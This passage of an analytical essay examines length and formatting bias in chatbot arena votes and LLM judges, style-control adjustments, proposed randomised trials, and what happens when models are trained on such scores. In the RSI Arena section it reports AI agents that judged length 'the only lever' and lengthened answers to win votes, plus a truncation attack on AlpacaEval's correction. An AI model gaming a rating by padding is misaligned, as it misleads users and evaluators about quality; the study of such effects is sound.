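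The table gives the rank correlations. The brackets hold the 95% interval for the change from the raw correlation.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 (−0.079 to +0.054) | 0.635 (−0.199 to +0.005) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 (−0.063 to +0.035) | 0.664 (−0.223 to +0.011) |
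| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 (−0.485 to +0.097) | 0.358 (−0.412 to +0.272) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 (−0.527 to +0.035) |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 (−0.149 to +0.073) | 0.336 (−0.364 to +0.022) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 (−0.367 to +0.209) | 0.303 (−0.806 to +0.182) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 (−0.314 to +0.199) | 0.539 (−0.192 to +0.549) |

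Adjusting for formatting lowered the agreement on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six, but every interval includes zero and some are very wide. The seven drops are also closer to one test than to seven, because the rankings come from the same votes, many of the same models appear in several rows, and models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on others.

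Neither adjustment exactly matches Arena's style control. The narrower one leaves out length, and the full one adds readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety, which may partly reflect content. The drop from 0.703 to 0.635 on the Epoch index could come from any of these, so it can't be attributed to length alone. The 38 models matched with the Epoch index also don't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, which would be especially useful to check because their ranks change so much on Compar:IA's website.

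Rankings adjusted for formatting seemed to agree slightly better with LMArena's July 2026 rankings than unadjusted ones did. The correlation rose from 0.792 to 0.800 with LMArena's raw overall ranking and from 0.701 to 0.773 with its style-controlled French ranking, but both increases could be due to chance. The full adjustment lowered the correlation in all four comparisons that Zilinskas and colleagues made, and one of these drops was statistically significant (a drop of 0.082 with the raw overall ranking). However, LMArena isn't really an outside measure of quality, because its voters may share the biases of Compar:IA's voters.

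These results are enough to reject a confident claim that adjusting makes the Compar:IA ranking a better guide to capability, but too imprecise to show that adjusting makes it a worse one.

### Can an exam detect thoroughness?

A benchmark question about the Git problem would probably be scored on whether the answer contains the command that undoes the last commit. The 40-token and 360-token answers would both get full marks, with no credit given for the warning about shared commits.

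Suppose a benchmark measures accuracy but not thoroughness, and models that write longer responses are no more accurate. Then whatever length adds to a raw rating is unrelated to the benchmark score, and subtracting it will improve the correlation, even if all of it was credit for thoroughness. A higher correlation with such a benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that the adjustment removes only bias.

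A fall in the correlation is also ambiguous. Newer models may be more capable and also use more formatting because developers have been improving both at once. Formatting would then help to predict benchmark scores even if it didn't help readers, and removing its effect on votes would lower the correlation. On Compar:IA, the models that format more tend to have higher ratings, so this could explain the small declines in the table.

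When correctness is all that matters, the adjustment seems to make little difference. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) turned five benchmarks with known answers into free-form questions. An LLM judge compared pairs of answers without seeing the answer key and chose the one it was more confident was correct. On four of the benchmarks, the resulting Bradley–Terry ranking had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the models' true accuracy and put only 6 to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall at which the judge did very badly, the ranking put 20% of pairs in the wrong order.

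When Remeli and Hardt then added the same four features as style control, agreement improved modestly on some benchmarks. They found this surprising, because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to use something other than correctness. Some of the cues it used were informative. One was "echo", in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. Echo had a correlation of about −0.5 with correctness, and the judge penalized it.

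So appearance can be a proxy for quality, and a longer answer can look worse. But Remeli and Hardt asked the judge only about correctness, and the 40-token Git answer is correct. They also limit their conclusions to tasks with a known answer.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then tested the chatbots on benchmarks and in their own arena. Progress on 12 capability benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the raw human ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones. After the agents had trained their chatbots further, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.30. With only ten models, any correlation below about 0.65 could be chance, so there is no sign that style control made the ratings agree better or worse with the benchmarks.

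Agreement depended far more on the type of benchmark than on the adjustment. In the first round, the raw human ratings correlated at 0.95 with WildBench, where an LLM judge rates whole chat answers, and at 0.10 with AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Voters ranked the chatbot with the best AIME score eighth of ten. Huang and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format, while people judge whole answers to their own questions and prefer complete, detailed ones.

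That is plausible, but the match with WildBench could also come from a shared bias toward long answers. The chatbots' median answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with their raw ratings, and an LLM judge that gives long answers higher scores would produce rankings similar to those of voters who prefer them. The benchmarks that come closest to measuring thoroughness tend to rely on judges, which may share the bias of the voters they are supposed to check.

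One of the ten chatbots shows how little of a change in answers a fixed-format test can detect. Its median answer in the arena grew from 61 tokens to 508 after the second round of training. Relative to a fixed reference model, its style-controlled rating rose by 172 points, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. An answer of 61 tokens leaves out a lot, so the new answers were probably much more useful. The adjustment may also have failed to remove the whole effect of such a large change in length. The benchmark scores changed too little to show which explanation is right.

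Benchmarks can also penalise presentation. The version of GPQA Diamond that Huang and colleagues used requires a last line of the form "Answer: X". One chatbot left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%.

Tests vary so much that the choice of benchmark can decide the outcome. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares Arena ratings with performance on many separate tasks for 13 models. It reports a correlation of about 0.97 for the best-matching task, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and weaker correlations for skills that Arena's users seldom need. With so few models and so many tasks, the best match is likely to have a high correlation even by chance.

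### Quality rated separately from preference

A more direct approach is to ask people which answer they prefer and have them rate each answer on specific qualities. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferred, Not Safer* with more than 700 clinicians from at least 28 countries. The clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of 13 models' answers to clinical questions. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure.

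The preferred answers were longer on average, but longer answers failed more often. Clinicians gave a failing score for accuracy to 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones, and a failing score for harmlessness to 50% and 23%. Harder cases probably explain part of this difference. Complicated cases call for longer answers, and failures were also more common when the case description was long (39% for accuracy, compared with 24% when it was short).

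The comparison of whole models is weak evidence for the same reason. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings and the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in only 7.2%, but the models didn't all face the same cases, and some of them had to read electrocardiograms, where nearly all answers failed. (A chart in the study gives a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures. The rates listed for 12 of the models give a value close to zero.)

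The individual votes are more informative because both answers in a pair respond to the same case. Elhassan and colleagues had 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician voted and rated both answers. The table is derived from the rates they report.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Same | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
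| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 39 to 46% of votes, the preferred answer wasn't rated higher on a given safety criterion. But nearly all of those votes were ties on that criterion. When clinicians rated one answer as more accurate, they preferred it about 97% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety, at least if we take the ratings at face value.

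However, the ratings may not be fully independent of the preferences. A clinician who already likes an answer may score it generously on everything. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites research by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. It would be better to have one group of clinicians vote and another rate the answers.

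Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different groups of features predict the votes. They used a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features are no help and 1 if they predict every vote perfectly. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the study calls the surface signal, reached 0.588. All the features together reached 0.731.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude from this that surface features outweigh safety. But clinicians rated completeness, and it is very close to what people who object to length adjustment mean by thoroughness. An answer that covers a drug interaction the doctor needs to know about is better in substance than one that omits it. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal, since their separate values add up to far more than 0.731. The answers that clinicians found complete and clear were mostly the ones they found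 accurate and harmless.

Regressing the study's votes on length and on the ratings of completeness and accuracy would estimate how much length affects the vote between two answers that clinicians rate as equally complete and accurate. That estimate is roughly the $\lambda$ an arena would need to deduct only the bias. The study's results don't include it because they report length, clarity and completeness as one group.

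Elhassan and colleagues propose a different correction. They reverse a clinician's vote if the clinician rated the rejected answer as more accurate or less harmful, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. This is crude, since the clinician might have had a good reason for the original preference, but it doesn't penalize an answer for being long. It requires ratings of every answer, which a public arena doesn't collect.

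Votes on answers to research questions suggest that voters notice more than length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates how citations affect human votes while controlling for length and content. More diverse citations were associated with an 11.7% higher win rate, but a larger total number of citations was associated with a 6.5% lower one. When the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, the win rate was 10.1% lower. These voters seem to have preferred a wider range of citations and marked down padding, at least when judging something as easy to check as a reference list.

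### Publishing both rankings

Since outside measures don't show which ranking is better, Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to choose the adjustments in advance and publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Readers could then see how much each model's rank depends on presentation.

They also want arenas to state what an adjustment removes, including any credit for completeness. Zilinskas and colleagues consider removing that credit defensible, as long as the arena describes it as a choice and doesn't claim to have found the one correct ranking. Compar:IA's site describes its adjustment as removing the influence of length and formatting, without mentioning completeness.

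## Experiments that change length or formatting and hold content fixed

Deducting only bias would require knowing $\lambda$, the effect of length itself on votes. Ordinary battles don't isolate this effect, because the longer answers may also be more thorough. An experimenter can solve this problem by choosing at random which answers to lengthen. Answers to simple and complicated questions are then equally likely to be lengthened, so the lengthened answers are, on average, no more thorough to begin with than the others.

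The main difficulty is that rewriting an answer to a different length usually changes its content too. If an edit makes an answer $\Delta L$ longer and $\Delta T$ more thorough, its log-odds of winning change by

$$\lambda\,\Delta L+\kappa\,\Delta T$$

where $\kappa$ is the effect of thoroughness on votes. The experiment measures $\lambda$ only if $\Delta T$ is zero. Pasting a needless summary onto the 40-token Git answer would probably meet this condition. Asking the model for more detail might not, since the model could respond by adding the warning about shared commits.

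### Asking for shorter and longer answers

AlpacaEval's verbosity test from 2024 has this problem. Dubois and colleagues told each model to be as detailed as possible, or as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table gives the LLM judge's win rates, in per cent, for each set of answers against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, length-controlled | Ordinary, raw | Ordinary, length-controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, length-controlled |
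|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, length control removes nearly all of the gain from extra detail, which falls from 14.3 points to 1.6. It removes a smaller share of the loss from being concise, which falls from 27.1 points to 8.1.

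The remaining 8.1 points could be bias that the correction missed. Nearly all the concise answers were presumably shorter than the baseline's, so the regression had little data for estimating the effect of length, and AlpacaEval's penalty on large length coefficients would have kept the correction small. Alternatively, the concise answers may have been worse. A model told to keep the "necessary information" could easily leave out a warning about shared commits that a user needs.

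Results for the other models suggest that content explains some of the remaining difference. From concise to detailed answers, Mixtral's length-controlled win rate hardly changes, while those of the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rise by about 12 points. Perhaps Mixtral mostly padded its longer answers, while Claude added useful content. But AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each set of answers, so the correction may instead have worked better for Mixtral.

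A flat score isn't always a good sign either. If asking for detail makes answers more helpful, a perfect measure of quality should rise, so Mixtral's score should stay flat only if its added detail was worthless. Dubois and colleagues, however, treat sensitivity to these instructions as a defect.

People also rarely preferred concise answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ran a similar test with GPT-4 Turbo and had 25 researchers and technology professionals judge the answers alongside the LLM judge. The people preferred the concise version to the ordinary one 10.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the LLM judge, and preferred the detailed version 61.6% of the time, compared with 65.8%.

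AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena had suggested that length affects the LLM judge much more than people. In this experiment, people reacted about as strongly as the judge. Lost content could explain this, since the prompt asked only for the most crucial points and the concise answers probably left out things readers wanted. But people may also share the judge's bias, and these raters were judging answers to set questions rather than their own.

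Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval questions within five word-count ranges. The LLM judge compared these answers with the model's ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
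| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The raw win rate peaks at around 700 words and then falls, so even this judge doesn't always favour longer responses. AlpacaEval's formula can't represent such a peak.

Between the last two rows, the raw rate falls by 4 points but the length-controlled rate falls by 18. Nearly all the answers in the longest range were presumably much longer than the baseline's, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of their length from that of their quality. The length-controlled rate of 36.2% is therefore probably a poor estimate of how good the 900-word answers were for their length.

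### Information mass and comparisons at similar length

Hu and colleagues argue that length is only a surface feature, and that judges reward longer answers because they contain more information. They split the quality $Q$ of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, as an annotator $e$ sees it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the annotator will accept the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which rises when an answer adds new material but not when it repeats itself.

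To test desirability, they prompted GPT-4 Turbo for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic but had roughly the same entropy as its ordinary answers. Each kind usually lost to the ordinary answers, while answers written to be especially relevant or logical won more than half of their comparisons. To test information mass, they used the concise and detailed prompts. Entropy and the judge's win rate both rose from concise to ordinary to detailed answers.

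The test of information mass doesn't separate the effect of information from the effect of length, because the detailed answers had more of both. Hu and colleagues also made answers longer without adding information, by pasting the ordinary answer three times in a row. These answers won less than half of the time, so the judge doesn't reward length regardless of content. But a whole answer repeated three times is easy to notice, and a judge might still reward subtler padding.

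Information mass also differs from thoroughness. When another prompt asked for long answers full of broad, unrelated details, the results had about as much entropy as the ordinary answers but lost to them heavily. Thoroughness requires content to be correct and relevant, so it depends on both of Hu and colleagues' components, and an entropy score couldn't replace length as a measure of thoroughness in style control.

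For a fairer comparison, Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. The references are GPT-4 Turbo's answers in the five word-count ranges. The table shows how three kinds of GPT-4 Turbo answers did against ordinary references and against references in the same word-count range. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance, logic and accuracy.

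| Answers | People, ordinary reference | People, similar length | LLM judge, raw | LLM judge, length-controlled | LLM judge, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 58.9% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

Length-controlled rates should match people's preferences between answers of similar length. By that standard, they are about 6 points too high for the concise answers, 2 points too low for the detailed ones and 9 points too low for the enhanced ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable because the length-controlled rates are far from people's preferences against the ordinary references. That test isn't quite fair, because length control is supposed to differ from preferences between answers of unequal length.

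The enhanced answers are the best evidence of overadjustment here. People preferred them to answers of similar length 58.9% of the time, so they seem to have had some advantage other than length, such as better content. The length-control regression removed that advantage along with the effect of length, so the enhanced answers scored no better than ordinary ones.

However, the references may have been weak for their length. A model required to write 600 words may pad its answer, while one that reaches that length without being told to may have enough content to fill it. Some of the 58.9% could reflect this difference rather than an advantage at equal length.

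Comparing responses of the same length still rewards using those words well. This method doesn't estimate a length coefficient, so unlike in a regression, the effect of thoroughness can't be attributed to length. But it gives no credit for deciding to write more. If the 360-token Git answer is compared with a reference of the same length that also covers shared commits, it gets no credit for covering them.

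How much credit for thoroughness matching removes depends on how much content the reference model adds when it writes a longer answer. Suppose that, for each standard deviation of length, a longer answer from the tested model is more thorough by $\delta$, and a reference answer written to match that length is more thorough by $\delta_r$. The regression deducts $\kappa\delta$ for thoroughness, whereas matching deducts $\kappa\delta_r$. If the reference model adds only padding, $\delta_r$ is zero and the tested model keeps the credit for its extra content. If the reference model adds as much thoroughness as the tested model, matching removes as much credit as regression does.

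AdapAlpaca also matches length only roughly, because each range spans 200 words. The 40-token Git answer is about 30 words long and would be compared with a reference from a group that averages 146 words. This may explain why matching barely changed the results for concise answers from two other models. People preferred Llama 3 70B's concise answers to GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers 5.7% of the time and to its short answers 7.2% of the time. For Qwen1.5 72B, the rates were 9.2% and 8.6%. The concise answers may still have been shorter than the references, or they may have left out too much to be preferred to references of any length.

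Matching removed about half of the advantage that people gave to the detailed and enhanced answers. The remaining advantage can't be mostly a reward for length, but the part that matching removed could have come from bias, thoroughness or both.

### Rewriting the same content

Translation is a better way to hold content fixed, because the source text determines what a translation should say. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied quality estimation metrics, programs that score a translation without comparing it to a correct one. Some of the metrics they tested were models trained on human ratings of translations, and the others were general language models instructed to find errors.

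One experiment lengthened passages by adding correct content. The researchers took human translations between English and ten other languages, which professionals had corrected and the researchers treated as free of errors, and joined consecutive segments into passages of one to five segments. Every passage was equally good, so the scores should have stayed the same. Instead, all six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the one-segment passages in every language, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100.

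In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the number of words and kept the content. A language model rephrased each translation several times, and an automatic check selected 1,851 pairs of versions with similar quality. Two professional bilingual raters then compared the versions in each pair without being told which was labelled as shorter. The raters rejected 92 pairs, leaving 1,759 that both considered equal in quality.

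| Metric | Prefers the longer version, from English | Prefers the longer version, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 (learned) | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| CometKiwi (learned) | 49.6% | 39.6% |
| xCOMET-XL (learned) | 47.6% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% | 57.8% |

An unbiased metric would prefer the longer version 50% of the time. With the content fixed, two of the three general language models had almost no preference for length, but Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer version nearly 60% of the time. This is a fairly strong preference, because the two versions differed by no more than 20 tokens in about 60% of the pairs.

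These results show that LLM judges sometimes have a pure length bias. They also show that judges can respond differently, even in opposite directions, to more words and to more content. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured wordier versions of the same translation, while the related Gemini 2.5 Pro marked passages down for containing more correct text. The size of either effect may not carry over to chatbot answers, since a translator isn't supposed to add helpful detail.

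The human check has a weakness too. If the raters preferred longer text, the longer version in a pair they rated equal would actually be slightly worse. An unbiased metric would then appear biased towards the shorter version.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite research ideas from 600 machine-learning papers. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains the original text of each idea and 14 rewrites. Some rewrites change only the style, for example by being wordier or more confident. Others remove the substance, introduce flawed logic or add substantive information. Six models judged the versions with and without related literature, for 27,000 evaluations in all.

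When the substance was the same, changing the style moved the four general-purpose judges' scores by 0.566 on average relative to a plain paraphrase, which controls for the small effect any rewriting might have. Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.185, and feasibility scores moved by 0.702. Style can legitimately affect how clear an idea is, so part of the overall shift isn't bias, but an idea's feasibility shouldn't depend on how confidently it is described.

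The judges also struggled to recognise substance. They gave the version with better substance a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs, and in 55.4% when the weaker version had more persuasive packaging. Equal scores count as failures, so these figures don't mean that the judges were guessing. Results varied widely between judges. Without literature, Qwen3.5 4B picked the plain, substantial version over the well-packaged weak one 94% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 1% of the time.

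No people took part in the judging, but two annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 93% preserved the substance. For the version with the most hype, which combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value, only 35 of 40 rewrites did. Even a model told to change only style therefore changes the content fairly often.

The line between style and substance is also hard to draw. Ji and colleagues count expanding the description "with additional detail" as a change of style, and adding substantive information as a change of substance. The annotators agreed that 37 of the 40 expanded versions had the same substance, so the distinction mostly worked. It would often be harder to make in answers to users' questions. An example of each Git command might be padding to an experienced programmer but the most useful part of the answer to a beginner.

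Ji and colleagues also tried to correct the judges by having another language model describe each text's style and warn the judge against rewarding it. The judge then chose content over style more often (85.3%), but the average shift due to style alone rose from 0.566 to 0.999, which Ji and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Such a warning can apparently make style matter more if the judge starts to penalize the style it used to reward. A smaller model that they trained for the task did better on both measures, with 89.9% and 0.501.

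### Weighing length against errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared the effect of length with the effect of mistakes. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve ways, then edited the answers by hand where needed. Six versions were about 100 words and six about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three had factual errors and two had language errors.

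GPT-4, Claude 1, 377 crowd workers from the United States and 20 experts with master's degrees compared the answers. The crowd workers and the two models judged 5,280 comparisons, and the experts judged a sample of 200. The table shows how many rating points a correct 100-word answer lost when it was half as long, and how many it lost when it had about three major factual errors.

| Judge | Loss from halving the length | Loss from major errors |
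|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 121 | 66 |
| Experts | 133 | 270 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 621 |
| Claude 1 | 268 | 341 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, by 1025 points to 970. One of the flawed answers recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The experts rated the short correct answers higher, by 1029 points to 892. If arena visitors judge answers as the crowd workers did, a long answer can win despite serious mistakes, and adjusting for length would remove some of that unearned credit.

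The crowd workers may not have read closely, even though the site made them wait 20 seconds before voting. Their agreement with the experts was barely better than chance. Careless voting pulls all ratings towards the middle, so inattention partly explains why errors lowered the ratings only slightly. The experts' figures are also uncertain, because some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons.

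This experiment holds correctness fixed but not thoroughness. A correct 50-word answer about stress may mention exercise and sleep but leave out meditation and professional help. The 121 points therefore include any value readers lost because the answer covered less. The two models also had explicit instructions to consider the level of detail.

Rating qualities separately helps a little in telling length bias from real differences in quality. Wu and Aji repeated the comparisons with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. In GPT-4's ratings, halving the correct answer lowered its score by 42 points for accuracy, 375 for helpfulness and 216 for language. We would expect the drop in helpfulness if the shorter answer covered less. But a short, correct answer has no worse grammar than a long one, so the drop in language looks more like a bias towards length that affects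 other judgments. The experts took off only 41 points for language and 229 for helpfulness.

Extra content can mislead a judge, just as extra words can. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tests models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park that the photograph doesn't show. The judge prefers an answer that invents a name to one that admits the photograph doesn't show it.

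Zou and colleagues used answers from two existing benchmarks with human preferences, without rewriting them. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, then measured whether a judge's agreement with people depended on which answer people preferred. On one benchmark, GPT-4o as the judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one.

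Among pairs of similar length, the difference fell to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the preference for informative answers therefore had little to do with length, and adjusting for length wouldn't remove it. GPT-4o's result is somewhat circular because GPT-4o both judged the answers and labeled which were informative, but this problem doesn't apply to Gemini's result.

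The comparison also assumes that people's preferences are right. If a person and a model both preferred an answer because of an invented detail, the comparison would count the model's judgment as correct. Still, the results are a reason for caution about defending long answers because they contain more. Detail makes an answer more thorough only if it is correct, and judges may also reward incorrect detail.

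### A randomised trial with human voters

None of these experiments measures $\lambda$ for people who vote on answers to their own questions. Zhang and colleagues used people only to check the rewrites, as did Ji and colleagues. Two other teams, Hu and colleagues and Wu and Aji, asked people to choose between answers, but the questions were set in advance, and neither team set out to vary formatting. The trial that LMSYS promised in 2024 could have provided this measurement.

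Formatting is easier to test than length, because an arena can remove it without changing a word. If the arena randomised headings, lists and bold type separately, it could also distinguish the effect of bold from that of lists, which is hard to do with a regression when models use them together. The measured effects wouldn't all be bias, because formatting can also help the reader.

For length, the trial needs to vary words and content separately. In the Git example, an editor could prepare four versions:

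| Content | Tight wording | Wordy version |
|---|---|---|
| Main command only | 40 tokens | 360 tokens, with the question restated and a closing summary |
| All three cases | About 150 tokens | 360 tokens |

Comparing the two versions in the top row shows the effect of adding words without adding content. Comparing the two in the right-hand column shows the effect of thoroughness at a fixed length. Wordiness may no longer win votes when the answer is already complete, and comparing the two versions in the bottom row tests this.

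A language model would have to make these edits while the user waits. Researchers already make similar edits offline to train reward models. The arena should hold back both answers until both are ready, because waiting time can affect votes. It should also have the model paraphrase the answers it doesn't lengthen, so that every answer in the trial has been edited. The padding should resemble what chatbots write, such as introductions, repeated points and offers of further help. If it is too clumsy, voters will vote against it, and the trial will underestimate the bias.

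Raters who don't see the votes would then check a sample of the edits, as the translators did for Zhang and colleagues. The arena could ask them to list the facts and warnings in each version, and the lists should be the same for a padded answer and its original. If it asked whether the two versions were equally good, the raters' own taste for length could affect their answers.

The arena would test these edits in ordinary battles between different models, because voters who saw an answer next to its own padded version would notice the repetition and might guess the purpose of the trial.

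The trial would need about 8,000 votes, a manageable number that is about 6% of the total in the Compar:IA study. LMSYS's length coefficient was about 0.25, and adjusting helps only if more than half of that is bias, so the trial has to distinguish a $\lambda$ of 0.25 from one of 0.125. The arena would lengthen one model's answer by one standard deviation in half of the battles and leave it unchanged in the rest. If the models are evenly matched, 8,000 votes would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Separate estimates for coding, writing and other tasks would each require about that many votes.

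A vote for a padded answer could reflect a real benefit, because some readers understand a point better when they see it twice. To check this, the arena could also ask a sample of voters a day later whether the answer had worked. For the Git question, voters would report whether they had recovered the commit and whether a colleague had already pulled it.

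## What happens when models are trained towards a length-adjusted score

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so an error that would mislead readers of a ranking changes how models write when the score is a training target. A raw score rewards padding if judges are biased towards length, and a score that deducts too much for length rewards leaving out useful content.

The overadjustment derivation shows where the line falls. Suppose a new passage makes an answer $\Delta L$ longer and $\Delta T$ more thorough. The raw score rises by $\lambda\,\Delta L+\kappa\,\Delta T$, so even a passage with no useful content pays. The adjustment then deducts $(\lambda+\kappa\delta)\,\Delta L$, which leaves

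$$\kappa\,(\Delta T-\delta\,\Delta L)$$

The adjustment removes the bias, but the passage now raises the score only if it adds more thoroughness for its length than extra text usually does. The table uses the invented values from earlier ($\lambda=0.10$, $\kappa=0.30$, $\delta=0.5$) for three passages, each one standard deviation long.

| Passage added to the Git answer | $\Delta T$ | Worth to the reader, in rating points | Change in raw score | Change in adjusted score |
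|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense warning about shared commits | 0.8 | +42 | +59 | +16 |
| Useful but loosely worded explanation | 0.3 | +16 | +33 | −10 |
| Closing summary | 0 | 0 | +17 | −26 |

Training towards the raw score favours all three passages, while training towards the adjusted score favours only the warning, so the reader loses a useful explanation.

The adjustment could also become less accurate as it leads developers to stop padding. The remaining length would then correlate more closely with thoroughness, so $\delta$ would rise and the deduction would remove more credit for content. With $\delta$ at 1, a model would lose 10 points even for the dense warning.

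In an extreme case, Dubois and colleagues tested truncated GPT-4 answers. The regression attributed the answers' losses to their length and raised their win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%, or to 12.2% with the penalty on large length coefficients. Nobody trained a model on this score, but training might produce a milder version, in which a model writes full answers where it is likely to win and short ones elsewhere.

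The attack works because AlpacaEval estimates the length coefficient from the model's own answers. It raised the length-normalised win rate, which uses only a model's average difference in length, by just 3.6 points. A single developer also has little influence over Arena's shared coefficient.

### Training on votes in RSI Arena

In RSI Arena, a study by Huang and colleagues, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot and then revised it after seeing how people had voted. In the first stage, each agent had up to six days and 1,000 GPU-hours for training. Visitors to an arena compared the resulting chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA Instruct, which NVIDIA had made from the same base model. In the second stage, in October 2026, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own chatbot, including the votes, and had three more days to improve it. A second arena compared the new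 versions, again with NVIDIA Instruct as the reference.

In the first arena, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. In the raw ranking, NVIDIA's chatbot led with 1,182 points, and the best of the other chatbots, one that GPT-6 Astra had trained, had 1,161. After adjustment for length and formatting, they were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095, although the 95% interval for NVIDIA's chatbot ran from 990 to 1,200.

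The agents weren't knowingly training towards an adjusted score. Their instructions said that the organisers would test the final models on hidden data and with human evaluators, and that better results would earn a higher bonus. The stated objective didn't mention length or style control. The battles came with a description of how the organisers had collected the votes, but not of the patterns in them. RSI Arena therefore tests training on votes, and uses the adjustment only to measure the results.

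Some agents noticed the effect of length anyway. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose between versions of its chatbot. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length alone did.

The table shows five of the ten chatbots before and after the second stage. The gaps are in rating points, relative to NVIDIA's chatbot in the same arena.

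| Agent | Median answer, in tokens | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −386 → −81 | −207 → −35 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −246 → −155 | −160 → −62 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −199 → −102 | −92 → −24 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −220 → −205 | −112 → −125 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −21 → −93 | +1 → +7 |

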